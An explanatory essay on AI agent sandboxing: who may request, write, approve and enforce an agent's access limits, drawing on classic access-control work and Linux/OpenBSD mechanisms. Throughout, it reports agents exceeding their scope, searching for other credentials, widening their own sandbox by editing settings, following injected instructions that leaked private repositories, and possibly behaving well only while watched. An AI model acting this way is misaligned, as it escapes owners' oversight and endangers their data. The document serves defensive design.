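# Should an AI agent configure its own sandbox? Requests, approval and outside enforcement

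## What an agent's sandbox is, and three ways an agent can influence it

An AI agent is a language model plus the software that lets it act by calling tools and running commands. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code read a project's files, edit them, run the tests and try again, often on the developer's own computer with all of the developer's access. To limit this access, both products include a sandbox, an environment that restricts which files, network addresses and system functions a running program can use. The policy is the set of written rules that define what the sandbox allows.

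Traditionally, a confined program has no part in setting its own limits, but an agent often does. Many products let the agent ask for more access during a task. Some agents start the containers in which their own code runs, and an agent that can write to the file holding its sandbox settings can change its policy without asking anyone. Whether this influence is acceptable depends on which part of the configuration the agent handles, and on where something can still stop the action between the model's output and a changed file.

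### From model output to effect

A language model only produces text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex turns some of that text into action. An ordinary program called the harness sends the model a prompt with instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which names a tool and its arguments. For Codex's shell tool, the arguments include a command, a working directory and a time limit. The harness carries out the tool call or refuses it. After running a command, it appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a message for the user, and a single turn can include hundreds of tool calls.

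People use "agent" and "harness" loosely. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* uses "coding agent" and "coding harness" more or less interchangeably, while noting that strictly the agent is the decision loop and the harness is the scaffold around it. Anthropic's glossary calls Claude Code the harness and Claude the model inside it. The difference between harness and model matters a good deal for confinement because programmers can read and test the harness's code, but nobody can know in advance what the model will output.

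When the harness runs a command, it starts a process that must go through the kernel (the core of the operating system) to open a file or a network connection. So the harness can refuse to start the command, or the kernel can refuse what the process then attempts. The harness has little information to base its decision on, since a line that starts a test suite reveals almost nothing about what the tests do. Agents routinely execute code that no human has reviewed, including build steps and scripts from package registries, and *Sandlock* (2026), a design for confining agent code on Linux, starts from this problem.

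That is why the sandbox works at the lower level. Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, explains that the operating system launches each command with reduced permissions, which every process the command starts inherits. The same limits therefore apply to Git, package managers and test runners (OpenAI, *Sandbox*). Codex also describes the sandbox in the prompt, including the writable folders, the state of the network and instructions on when to ask the user. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of agent design, similarly treats the sandbox as a "cognitive boundary" because it changes what the model has to reason about. The kernel would enforce the same limits even if the model disregarded the description in the prompt.

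The enforcement point is the component that actually blocks or permits an action. Some controls resemble one but rely on the confined program to enforce the limit on itself. Wiesen's first Windows prototype limited network access mainly through environment variables that sent traffic to a dead address. Programs that honoured the variables lost their connection, but those with their own networking code stayed connected. Wiesen calls this protection "advisory". Hostile code could easily bypass it, as could plenty of well-meaning code that never checked the variables. The current version runs commands under separate Windows accounts, and firewall rules block all outbound traffic from the account meant for offline work.

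### Files, networks and kinds of isolation

According to Wiesen, Codex can by default read files almost anywhere, but it can write only in the workspace (the directory in which the user started it) and has no internet connection unless the user wants one. Because Codex can read so much, it is mainly the network limit that keeps secrets on the machine. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that file limits and network limits each fail without the other. A compromised agent can send out the user's private keys if the network is open, or escape the sandbox and reach the network if the file system is open. Claude Code routes sandboxed traffic through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox that checks which domains a process may contact.

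Sandboxing is meant to reduce interruptions as well as improve safety. A user who trusts the limits doesn't need to approve each command, and Anthropic says that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. However, Anthropic notes in its guide to isolating Claude Code that a sandbox of this kind doesn't stop the files an agent reads from being sent to the model's provider.

The lightest form of isolation is a set of operating-system rules attached to a process, such as Seatbelt on macOS or bubblewrap and seccomp on Linux. The agent still works on the user's real files and with the user's tools. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a heavier sandbox, finds that sandboxes that use operating-system or language-level isolation dominate the market. It lists those of Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and Grok Build among them.

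A container gives a group of processes their own view of the file system, the network and other processes, but they still use the host machine's kernel. shayon.dev's *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* puts that kernel at 40 million lines of C. A flaw in how the kernel parses a malformed network packet affects every container on the host. The operating-system rules above also depend on a shared kernel.

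A virtual machine has its own kernel, and Anthropic ranks a dedicated one as the strongest separation among the options it compares. But it also separates the agent from the user's work. Wiesen considered Microsoft's disposable virtual machine for Codex and rejected it, partly because Codex had to act on the user's actual project and tools, and partly because Windows Home doesn't include it.

However strong a sandbox is, it restricts only what runs inside it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) states that sandboxing is effective only if it mediates all relevant effects. Codex's own sandbox covers its shell tool, but tools from MCP servers (add-on programs that give the agent more tools) have to enforce their own limits. Claude Code's built-in sandbox, which is off by default, also covers shell commands but not the built-in file tools, MCP servers or hooks (commands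 that the harness itself runs). Users who turn it on may well think it covers more. Anthropic advises anyone who wants a single boundary around everything to run the whole Claude Code process in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime.

### How the agent gets a say

An agent can influence its confinement at the start by choosing the environment where its code runs. Docker, the container company, describes agents that start new containers on demand to run code they have generated. If the agent runs in a container, it needs the right to create others, and the usual way to grant that right is a privileged mode that greatly weakens the agent's own container.

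While working, the agent can ask for more access than its sandbox allows. Codex does this when a command needs the network or an edit falls outside the workspace, and Claude Code has a similar procedure. A widening request like this changes nothing until someone grants it.

An agent can also write the policy itself, sometimes because a user asks it to draft the rules and sometimes because of a file permission that nobody thought about. Claude Code lets users switch off the file limits and keep the network limits. Anthropic warns that a command running in that state, with automatic approval on, can write to the settings file and so widen its own access on the next run. Codex guards against the equivalent problem by keeping the agent's own configuration folder read-only, even inside an otherwise writable workspace, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

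Somebody can refuse a change that an agent requests to its sandbox policy, but if the agent edits the policy itself, the change takes effect when the harness next reads it. The edited policy looks like any other.

These routes overlap. OpenAI's example container for Codex keeps its image, container settings and outbound firewall script in one folder of the repository, so an agent that edits that folder both writes policy and chooses the next environment.

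### Four powers

Because of that overlap, it is more useful to ask who holds which power. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an arrangement that keeps the powers largely separate.

| Power | What the holder does | Holder at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | Requests access beyond the current sandbox | Codex |
| Writing | Sets the rules in the policy | Administrators, whose requirements users cannot override |
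| Deciding | Grants or refuses a request | The user, or a reviewing model |
| Enforcing | Blocks or permits the action itself | The sandbox and a network proxy |

The approver is the person, model or fixed rule that makes the decision. Choosing an environment counts as writing the whole configuration at once. For example, OpenAI's *Permissions* lists three built-in profiles, and selecting the one for full access removes the local sandbox restrictions.

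The powers can also merge. In the Claude Code mode that bypasses permissions, a retry outside the sandbox normally runs without a prompt, so the agent decides on the retry by requesting it.

### Three threat cases

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. In two of them, overeagerness and honest mistakes, the agent errs without hostile intent. For example, when a user asked one agent to clean up old branches, it tried to delete branches on the remote server. Another agent hit an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other credentials.

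In prompt injection, text in a file, web page or tool result makes the model follow an outsider's instructions. The agent then makes requests that serve the outsider, though they still arrive under the agent's name.

The remaining case is an agent that violates its limits to pursue a goal. Anthropic wrote that it evaluates every model for this but did not see it in practice. That judgement was about the models of early 2026, and a sandbox that depends on it staying true is poorly designed.

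A kernel rule that blocks a connection works regardless of what caused the agent to attempt it. An approver has a harder task, because they have to judge the agent's request, and how much they should believe it depends on what caused the agent to make it.

### A missing package

Suppose an agent has to fix a failing test. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists the usual steps: run the tests, read the error, find and read the relevant source files, edit them, and run the tests again. This time the error points to a missing package. The agent would have to download it from a registry, a server that provides libraries to package managers, but the sandbox has no network access. The agent can do everything else within its limits.

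Planning could have avoided the problem. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex has a setup phase with network access for installing specified dependencies, after which the agent works offline by default. If nobody specified this package, someone could now open the whole network, open only the registry, or let the one install command run outside the sandbox. Even the narrower options carry some risk, since any route out can leak data the agent can read.

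An agent that can edit the policy can add the registry itself, while one that can only ask needs an approver to judge the request. Anthropic's automatic approver makes a default exception for packages already declared in the project's manifest, its list of dependencies. This exception seems sensible, but the manifest is a project file, and the agent routinely edits project files, so the exception depends on a reliable check that the package was listed before the agent started work.

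Any of the three threat cases can produce this request. The agent may have the package's name wrong. A planted line in the documentation may have directed it to an attacker's package. Or the agent may want network access for something else and use the package, which really is missing, as a pretext.

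## Why the confined party has a conflict of interest

An approver sees the same request for the missing package in all three threat cases. Computer security researchers faced a similar problem half a century ago, when people began to share computers on which any user could run any program. They solved it by having someone other than the program set the program's limits. Most of their reasoning also applies to agents. The parts that apply poorly matter too, because those are where agents tend to get a say in setting their own limits.

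### The reference monitor

Anderson wrote *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to work on one machine. A barrier around the machine is useless against a hostile user who has a legitimate account and can write programs, so Anderson's panel wanted to limit each running program to what was "authorized (by an external authority)" for its user.

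The panel proposed a mechanism called the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to read, write or execute something, the monitor checks the attempt against a table of permitted accesses and allows or blocks it. Anderson required that nobody be able to tamper with the monitor, that every access go through it, and that it be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson added that any code that escapes the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standard. One example was the HIS 635, a commercial machine whose hardware kept each user's program inside its own memory. Most of its operating system ran with that check suspended, even when working on a user's behalf, so the operating system counted as part of the monitor. At 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, it was far too large to verify.

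If an agent can edit its own policy, the kernel still checks every access and its code is unchanged. But the agent now writes the table the kernel uses, so the authority is no longer external. The monitor is also no longer protected from tampering, since rewriting the table achieves whatever rewriting the monitor would. And because the agent is now part of the security mechanism, the owner would have to verify it, which nobody knows how to do for a language model. Only the requirement that every access be checked is still met, so a log would show the monitor working normally and approving everything.

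*Kairos* (2026) is a design for controlling what agents do to the outside world. Its trusted computing base (all the code that must be correct for the confinement to hold) consists only of the isolation layer, the monitor and the host. The design assumes that the model, its tools, its memory and every process it starts may be fully adversarial.

*When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (2026) examines a less strict arrangement in software called Dispach, which describes an agent in a single file. The agent can change that file through a configuration tool without asking anyone. The tool allows changes to what the agent can do, such as which tools are enabled. It blocks changes to scope, such as who may send the agent messages, even when the owner requests them in the conversation, because it can't distinguish the owner's messages from a stranger's. These limits hold only if every change goes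 through the tool's check, but the agent can use the tool to enable a shell and then rewrite the file directly.

Putting the rule in the model's instructions would be worse. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which compares agents with operating systems, points out that a rule in the prompt reaches the model in the same input as the untrusted data it is meant to control, so the data can override it. The check has to be outside the model, and it also has to cover every path.

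### Who may change the rules

The textbook chapter *Access Control Fundamentals* separates the specification of who may do what from the monitor that enforces it. Controls differ in who may change the specification. The glossary in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) calls a control discretionary if the creator of an object may change who has access to it. A developer who lets a colleague read a file is using discretionary control. Under mandatory control, an administrator sets rules that users and their programs cannot change.

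Discretionary control works tolerably well as long as a program does what its user wants. An agent that runs under the developer's account can loosen the permissions on anything the developer owns, possibly including the sandbox settings. The policy therefore needs to be mandatory for the agent, even if the developer can still change it.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a mandatory system of this kind. Each agent, tool and database has fixed labels, and rules based on those labels determine which sequences of actions are allowed. In the paper's tests on benchmarks of prompt injection and related attacks, no attack succeeded, and the agents completed about as many tasks as unprotected ones.

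Saltzer and Schroeder also listed eight design principles, which Levchenko (2017) reprints in *Principles*, for a university security course. Least privilege means that every program and user should work with the fewest privileges the job requires. They argue that this limits the damage from "an accident or error", so the principle applies even to an agent that nobody suspects. Fail-safe defaults mean that access starts at none and someone has to justify each addition. Complete mediation means that every access must be checked, as Anderson also required. Separation of privilege requires two keys held by different parties, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to defeat the protection. An agent that approves its own requests holds both keys, which removes this safeguard.

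In some systems, a program that holds a right can copy it to others, and *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* also warns that the original owner may never learn who has it. The same problem arises when agents start other agents. To address it, *L3M* (2026), a harness for agents that extend themselves, lets an agent issue grants to its child agents but never to itself, and a child never starts with more access than its parent.

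### The confused deputy

None of this requires the confined program to be hostile. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a nearly true story about a compiler at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

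The compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when someone gave the compiler the extra permission. Hardy argues that the compiler held authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and had no way to indicate which one it was using for a given write. He proposes capabilities, unforgeable tokens that each identify a file and authorise access to it. To make the compiler write to the billing file, the user would have had to give it a capability for that file, which the user didn't have.

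An agent is a deputy that is much easier to confuse than the compiler, which at least kept the user's file name separate from its own. A model receives the user's request and a stranger's web page as one stretch of text. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a reported case in which an instruction planted in a public code repository steered an agent into reading its user's private repositories and publishing their contents. One common kind of access token gives such an agent about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and they work on every repository its user can access. Summarising one repository's open issues takes only two of these tools, both read-only.

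Least privilege would have stopped this attack, because a token limited to the one repository would have left no extra access to exploit. But if the agent can widen its own access, the stranger who controls the text can make it do so. Ji and colleagues show that the confusion can spread between agents when one agent's message leads another with more access to act on its behalf.

### Where the old principles fit badly

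The classic principles assume a finished program. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes what happens without one. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs and a reviewer can compare the list with the code. An agent has only a request in ordinary language. If the request is to comment on a particular issue in GitLab, a site for managing code, the agent needs write access to one comment box. If the next request is to summarise the issue, the right policy changes, and by then the agent's context may already contain untrusted text that could influence any new policy derived from that context.

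The same paper finds that many agent designs make the model part of the trusted computing base. A monitor that correctly refuses 99% of unauthorised attempts is of limited use when an attacker can keep looking for the other 1%. The paper also argues that better training is unlikely to remove prompt injection, because agents have to follow some instructions they come across. A tool's documentation, for example, is outside text that is supposed to change what the agent does.

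Shell commands add to the difficulty because it is hard to tell from a command what its effects will be. *Tether* (2026), a monitor for agents that work in a terminal, notes that earlier monitors assumed structured calls whose arguments made their meaning and targets clear. A monitor that watches effects, as Kairos does, does not have to interpret the command, but someone must write the policy in terms of effects.

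Approval can also go out of date. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that when an agent installs a plugin or package, the permissions somebody approved "no longer describe the executing agent". One remedy it considers is to tie the agent's credentials to a fingerprint of its configuration, so that any change requires a new authorisation.

The unreliable model and the drifting configuration are both reasons not to let the agent set its own limits. The changing policy is a reason to involve it, because someone has to work out what each new task needs, and the agent is already there.

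### What the owner and the agent each stand to gain

A simple calculation shows why that is awkward. Suppose the task needs a certain permission with probability u, and finishing the task is worth V. Granting the permission leads to misuse, whatever the cause, with probability m, and misuse causes a loss of L. The owner's expected gain from granting it is uV and the expected loss is mL, so the owner should grant it only if uV exceeds mL.

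An agent scored only on whether it completes the task gets credit for V, but L doesn't enter its score. It does best by asking whenever uV exceeds its own effort of asking, which is usually a little text and a short wait. A conflict of interest in this sense doesn't require the agent to want anything, only that its training or instructions reward completion and leave out the owner's losses.

The figures below, which are illustrative rather than measured, compare opening the whole network with opening only the host that holds the missing package.

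| | Whole network | One host |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the task needs it (u) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Value of finishing (V) | $20 | $20 |
| Expected gain (uV) | $1 | $1 |
| Chance of misuse (m) | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| Loss from misuse (L) | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected loss (mL) | $50 | $0.50 |
| What the owner should do | Refuse | Grant |
| What the agent does | Ask | Ask |

The agent asks in both columns because its own calculation is the same in each. If asking costs it the equivalent of one cent, it will ask for the whole network whenever the chance of needing it is above 1 in 2,000. For the owner, granting the whole network is a bad deal even if the task certainly needs it, since finishing is worth $20 and the expected loss is $50. Restricting access to one host makes the grant worthwhile by bringing the chance of misuse below 1 in 50,000, the point at which the owner breaks even. It must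 be the right host, because access to the wrong one doesn't help with the task.

An agent's request to change its sandbox does no harm by itself if whoever decides weighs the benefit against the possible loss to the owner. The conflict of interest becomes a problem when the agent makes the decision, or when the approver accepts the agent's account of the benefit and overlooks the loss.

One could instead charge the agent for access, so that it takes the loss into account. Parkinson and colleagues trace this idea to a 2004 proposal by JASON, a group of US government science advisers, to price access to classified documents in risk tokens. Later schemes for employees relied partly on self-interest, since someone who used up a budget quickly was more likely to face an audit. Parkinson and colleagues observe that an agent "has no fear of audit" and no inherent reason to save its budget.

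The proposal still shows the agent a price, which rises with the power of the permission and the danger of the combination. Suppose the ceiling forbids combining untrusted input, sensitive data and an outside channel in one session. Having one of them multiplies the price by 1.5, having two multiplies it by 3, and the agent cannot buy the third. A separate component enforces the ceiling and the budget whether or not the agent responds to prices. The paper presents this as a research agenda and does not yet show that agents would choose more modest permissions.

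### Would a well-trained agent still have an opposed interest?

In the model, the agent is scored only on completing the task, but developers can train agents for other goals too. If an agent had learned to care about the owner's losses as much as the owner does, the two calculations would give the same result. How much this training helps depends on which of the three threat cases concerns the owner.

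It helps most with overeagerness and honest mistakes. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 544 simulated tasks with no attacker involved. Each task came with three low-privilege tools and three high-privilege ones, any of which could do the job. Some calls to the low-privilege tools failed because of temporary problems such as a connection error. The study counted a violation when a model used a high-privilege tool before trying every adequate low-privilege one.

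Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of cases, and the small open model Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Restraint therefore varies widely between models, and it weakens after failures even in one of the most restrained. GPT-5.2 went straight to a high-privilege tool in only 5 cases, but turned to one after trying one low-privilege tool in 13 cases and after trying two in 35. Sandboxes cause failures by design, so a confined agent may face this pressure more often than most agents, although Yang and colleagues tested only failures unrelated to privilege.

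Training aimed at the problem has some effect. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a small model to use no more authority than a task requires. In a test of 400 tasks, the share with excess authority fell by 6.99 percentage points and the model kept its other abilities. They recommend using such training in addition to permission gates and sandboxing, not as a replacement. That seems right, because in the model above training lowers m but leaves L unchanged, and m would have to fall fiftyfold before opening the whole network broke even.

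Prompt injection hardly depends on the agent's own interests. An agent that shares all of its owner's goals can still mistake a planted instruction for part of its task and act on it, just as Hardy's compiler served its user faithfully. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a survey of risks in AI-written software, concludes that better detection can reduce such failures but not eliminate them. It recommends that explicit constraints determine an agent's authority, whatever someone gets the model to do.

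In the remaining case, an agent violates its limits to pursue a goal. Good training would make external limits unnecessary in this case, and the objection assumes that the training worked. An owner can't confirm that by watching the agent behave well, since an agent with other aims would also have reason to behave well while watched. Much of the research leaves this case out. Ji and colleagues assume that agents don't escalate unless hostile input prompts them, so their perfect score doesn't cover an agent that escalates on its own. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) applies Saltzer and Schroeder's list to agents and also assumes that the user's own agent is benign.

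*Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) studies several agents that share one infrastructure, where permissions follow roles and change slowly while assignments change by the hour. It argues that an agent should respect its assignment even when nothing technical stops it from doing otherwise, because scoping permissions to each task "is not achievable in real systems". If so, security will always depend partly on the agent's own restraint, which is a good argument for training that restraint and testing it. But this doesn't justify letting the agent change the outer limits, because they are the only protection left when restraint fails.

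### Does the agent know best what the task needs?

The agent that met the missing package has read the error, looked at the code and seen which command failed, while the owner may have written one sentence and left. The agent therefore knows more about what access the task needs. This matters because, as Christodorescu and colleagues point out, the right policy is known only once the task is known. An owner who ignores the agent will either grant too much in advance or leave it stuck, so the agent should be able to request access and explain what it is for.

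Even as advice, an agent's estimate of the access it needs tends to be too high. *FORTIS* (2026), a benchmark of excess privilege in ordinary use, found that models faced with several targets chose a tool that covers them all when they could have used a narrow tool repeatedly. They also chose a more powerful tool when a narrower one lacked an optional feature. In the 720 episodes of *OverAct* (2026), which measures how far agents go beyond a request, giving agents an exact list of permitted tools greatly reduced what they accessed without lowering task completion, so they had been using access they didn't need. In practice, nobody has such a list beforehand. An agent usually knows a way to finish the task, but not necessarily the way that needs the least access.

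Deciding whether to approve a request takes more than an estimate of need. In the cost model, the agent has good information about u and perhaps some about V. But it may not know what else the owner keeps on the machine or what a leak would cost, and L depends on both. m includes the chance that the agent is acting on injected text, which the agent is especially badly placed to judge. In the first column of the table, raising u from 0.05 to 1 lifts the expected gain from $1 to $20, but the owner should still refuse, so even perfect knowledge of the task would not be enough to decide.

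Designs that let the agent set its own permissions offer little security. *AC4A* (2026) describes an access control system with a mode in which the agent does this and retries until the blocked action works. The paper calls this mode "not secure at all beyond logging" and considers it most secure for users to set permissions by hand. On phones, where permission requests appear as pop-ups, *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) finds that agents intent on finishing a task can accumulate permissions they don't need. People also grant unneeded permissions out of habit, but that weakens the case for a human approver more than it strengthens the case for letting the agent decide.

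An agent's choice of permissions can't do much harm if the owner has fixed the set it chooses from in advance and the expected gain from each permission exceeds the expected loss. *AgentBetta* (2026), a small agent that adjusts its own configuration to the task, works this way. It predicts what it needs, but it can expand its permissions only within a set that someone else has defined. Its evaluation doesn't prove the design secure, because a shared enforcement layer blocked forbidden actions for every agent in the comparison.

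Even then, the owner has to check combinations of permissions. Reading a private repository, reading a public issue and posting to an outside site may each pass the owner's calculation, but together they let an instruction planted in the issue leak the private code. Giving up one permission before taking the next doesn't help, because the agent keeps what it has read. Parkinson and colleagues therefore count every permission the agent has held since the session began, including those it has given up.

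## Requests that can only reduce access

A request for less access can only reduce the access the requester already has, so it makes misuse neither more likely nor more harmful, whoever makes it and for whatever reason. The owner therefore has little to weigh, whereas a request for more access requires weighing the gain against the possible loss. Operating systems have long let ordinary programs reduce their own access without an administrator's approval, and some sandboxes for agents now use the same mechanisms.

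### The subset condition

Let A₀ be the set of things a program can do when it starts, such as reading a certain folder or connecting to a certain port, and let Aₙ be the set after its nth request. Requests can only reduce access if Aₙ₊₁ ⊆ Aₙ at every step, so that everything allowed after a request was already allowed before it. Therefore Aₙ ⊆ A₀ however many requests the program makes, and whoever chose A₀ has limited the damage for the whole run. For these reductions to last, the program must also have no other way to regain the access it gave up, such as restarting itself to reset its sandbox.

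A hostile program can use such requests to stop itself from working, but it shouldn't be able to harm anyone else. The Linux manual page *seccomp(2)* describes how a request to restrict access could cause such harm. Some programs start with administrator rights no matter who runs them, and give up those rights when they no longer need them. If the process that starts such a program could filter its system calls (the requests a program makes to the kernel), it could make the kernel falsely report that the rights were gone. The program would then keep running as administrator.

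Linux requires an unprivileged process to set a flag called no_new_privs before it restricts itself. After that, the process can't gain extra rights by starting a privileged program. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2024), an account of a Linux sandboxing mechanism by its developer, gives the general rule that a process should be able to restrict only itself and processes with equal or lower privileges.

### pledge and unveil

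OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, has a system call named pledge. According to OpenBSD's *pledge(2)*, the kernel groups its services into about three dozen subsystems, such as reading files, using the internet or starting other programs. A program gives the kernel a list of promises, which name the subsystems it will still need, and loses access to the rest. It can shorten the list later but can't lengthen it. If the program tries to use a subsystem that isn't on the list, the kernel normally kills it with a signal it can't catch, though the program can choose to receive an error instead.

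The restriction is weaker when the process starts another program. Unless the first program has set a second list of promises for the new one, the new one runs with no pledge and, in the manual's words, "hopefully makes a new pledge soon". A program that gives up network access but keeps the right to start other programs can therefore regain that access through one of them, which breaks the subset condition. This matters a lot for coding agents because most of their work consists of starting other programs.

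A companion call restricts file paths. According to OpenBSD's *unveil*, the first call hides the whole file system except for one path, and the program specifies which operations it needs there. Later calls "can open it up more", as OpenBSD's *What is Unveil* puts it, so access grows with each request until the program locks the list and makes the restriction final. After that, an unlisted path appears not to exist, and a forbidden operation on a listed path returns an error. Programs that the process starts do not inherit these restrictions.

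### seccomp and Landlock

On Linux, a process can install a seccomp filter, a small program that the kernel runs on every system call the process makes. The filter examines the call's number and arguments, and its result determines whether the kernel allows the call, returns an error, refers it to a supervising process, kills the caller or takes some other action. Child processes inherit the filter, and it stays in force when a process starts a different program, so the gap in pledge doesn't arise. A process can add more filters if the earlier ones still permit it. The kernel runs all of them and applies the strictest result, so a new filter can't allow a call that an earlier one blocks.

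A seccomp filter can't read the memory that a system call argument points to, so it can't identify the file a process is trying to open. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* states that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox" and describes it as a tool for sandbox developers.

Landlock adds rules about files and network ports. According to Salaün's *Landlock* (2026), the kernel's guide to using it, a process first lists the kinds of action the kernel should deny by default, such as writing files or making TCP connections. It then adds exceptions, for example for reading one directory or connecting to port 53. Finally it applies this ruleset to itself, and the kernel attaches the ruleset to the process as a layer. Child processes created afterwards inherit the layer. A forbidden action returns an error, and the process keeps running.

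A process can add layers but never remove one, and an action succeeds only if every layer allows it. If R is the set of actions that a new ruleset allows, then Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ ∩ R. This intersection is always a subset of Aₙ, so the subset condition holds even if the ruleset is badly written or malicious. A careless ruleset restricts less than intended. For instance, if the process forgets to list a kind of action, R contains every action of that kind, and the new layer doesn't restrict them.

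Landlock's restrictions have gaps. It checks most file rights when a process opens a file, so files that were already open remain usable. Child processes that started before the restriction are not bound by it, as Salaün shows with a process tree. The network rules specify ports but can't distinguish between hosts, and Landlock can't yet restrict some operations, such as changing a file's permissions. It also depends on correct kernel code, and one flaw, since fixed, let a process widen its access by renaming or linking files in unusual directory arrangements.

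### An honest author and a late attacker

These mechanisms suit a program whose author knows what it will need, means to restrict it and does so before any hostile input arrives. Salaün assumes that software starts out trustworthy and may turn malicious once an attacker compromises it. An image viewer, for example, can give up network access before it opens its first image. If a malicious image then exploits a flaw in the viewer, the attacker controls a process without network access. OpenBSD likewise intends unveil for programs whose developers have designed its use carefully, and warns that programs "misbehave badly when their files unexpectedly disappear".

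The same assumption shapes the advice for when the protection isn't available. Salaün recommends a best-effort approach, and the guide's sample code carries on unrestricted if the kernel doesn't support Landlock. Continuing when a check or sandbox isn't working is called failing open. This makes sense for trusted software, because the restriction is an extra and users still want the program to run. But if nobody has reviewed the code, failing open means running it with no sandbox.

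The harness fits these assumptions well, since its programmers can test it with the restrictions in place and have it give up access at startup. The model fits them badly because nobody knows in advance what it will do. An agent that restricts itself before it reads the project has to guess what access it will need. If it waits until afterwards, it may already have read a planted instruction that can persuade it to keep the permission the attacker wants. Self-restriction is still safe to allow, because it can't take the agent beyond A₀ in either case, but the owner can't count on it to achieve anything.

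The conflict of interest that leads an agent to ask for too much access also gives it little reason to restrict itself. With the earlier illustrative figures, an agent would lose $1 in expected task value by permanently giving up its access to the whole network, and would get nothing in return if it were scored only on completion. The owner would avoid an expected loss of $50.

Restricting individual commands avoids much of this problem. The harness can start a process for one command and restrict that process without restricting itself. A Landlock restriction lasts only as long as the processes it applies to, so when the command finishes, the agent still has any access it might need later. Ordinary code also decides what to restrict, instead of the model.

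### Sandlock

*Sandlock*, from May 2026, combines Landlock and seccomp in this way. It assumes that the confined command may run code an attacker has influenced, or read data an attacker controls. It trusts the kernel, its own supervising process and the agent runtime (roughly, the harness). It does not cover flaws in the kernel, side channels (leaks through indirect signals such as timing), local attackers who already have high privileges, or deliberate exhaustion of the kernel's resources. Because Sandlock trusts the runtime, it will enforce whatever policy the model chooses for a command if the runtime lets the model make that choice.

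Fixed rules, such as which folders a command may write to, go to the kernel before the command starts. The supervisor makes the decisions that depend on events during the run, such as which address a process is trying to reach. It fails closed, which is the opposite of the best-effort approach. If it can't decide safely, for instance because another process might change a command's arguments between the check and their use, it denies the call.

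The host application can also tighten the limits while a command is running. It supplies a function that the supervisor calls on certain events, such as the start of a new program. In the missing-package example, the installation needs the registry but the later tests don't, so the function can withdraw network access for the rest of the run when the test runner starts. The function would recognise the test runner by its name, but hostile code can rename a tool or reimplement it. *Sandlock* therefore uses a command's name only as a cue for tightening and relies on the kernel rules and the network list for containment.

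The paper presents this function as a way to tighten policy, but the docs.rs documentation for *sandlock-cli 0.8.3* also lists calls that grant network access and allow paths. The host's code makes these calls, so the confined command can't use them to widen its own access. The kernel guarantees the subset condition for the Landlock layers, but for the rules that the supervisor enforces, the condition depends on how the function is written.

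Restricting every command is practical only if it adds little delay, since an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute. On the workstation in the paper's tests, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a trivial command, and starting the same command in Docker took about 44 times as long as under Sandlock. The database server Redis handled 75,200 write requests per second inside the sandbox and 75,500 outside it. Messages that the supervisor has to check add more delay, about 35 microseconds per round trip in one test, but this is small compared with a call to a language model, which takes at least a tenth of a second.

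There is less evidence that the confinement works. The paper reports ten checks, such as whether a command could read a folder outside its permitted area, and all ten gave the result the policy required. These checks confirm that the rules work in straightforward cases, but the evaluation, which the paper calls preliminary, did not include an attacker trying to get out or an agent doing real work.

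*Sandlock* reports several other gaps. The sandbox can capture changes to files and discard them afterwards, but it can't undo a network request. Its memory and process limits work better against buggy code than against code written to exhaust the machine's resources. The paper still recommends a lightweight virtual machine for hostile workloads from several customers on one computer.

It also refuses to run on kernels that lack the Landlock features it needs, rather than running with less protection without warning. By August, Multikernel's *sandlock Go SDK* (2026), a programming interface to the sandbox, had options for running on older kernels with some protections weakened or disabled. Sometimes the sandbox can't run without these options, but the owner should decide whether to use them, since an agent that could set them would be writing its own policy.

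Sandlock can also confine the process that calls it, so an agent runtime can drop some of its own access after startup. According to the paper, this covers files and the network, but according to the documentation for version 0.8.3, it covers only files and can't be reversed. The supervisor's more flexible rules aren't available in this mode because the supervisor has to be a separate parent process.

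### Passing access to a subagent

Some agents start a second agent, called a subagent, to do part of a task. Under the subset condition, the parent agent may give the subagent no more access than it has itself. The L3M harness applies this rule to the grants it issues. Landlock applies it to processes, since a child process inherits every layer of restrictions its parent has and can only add more.

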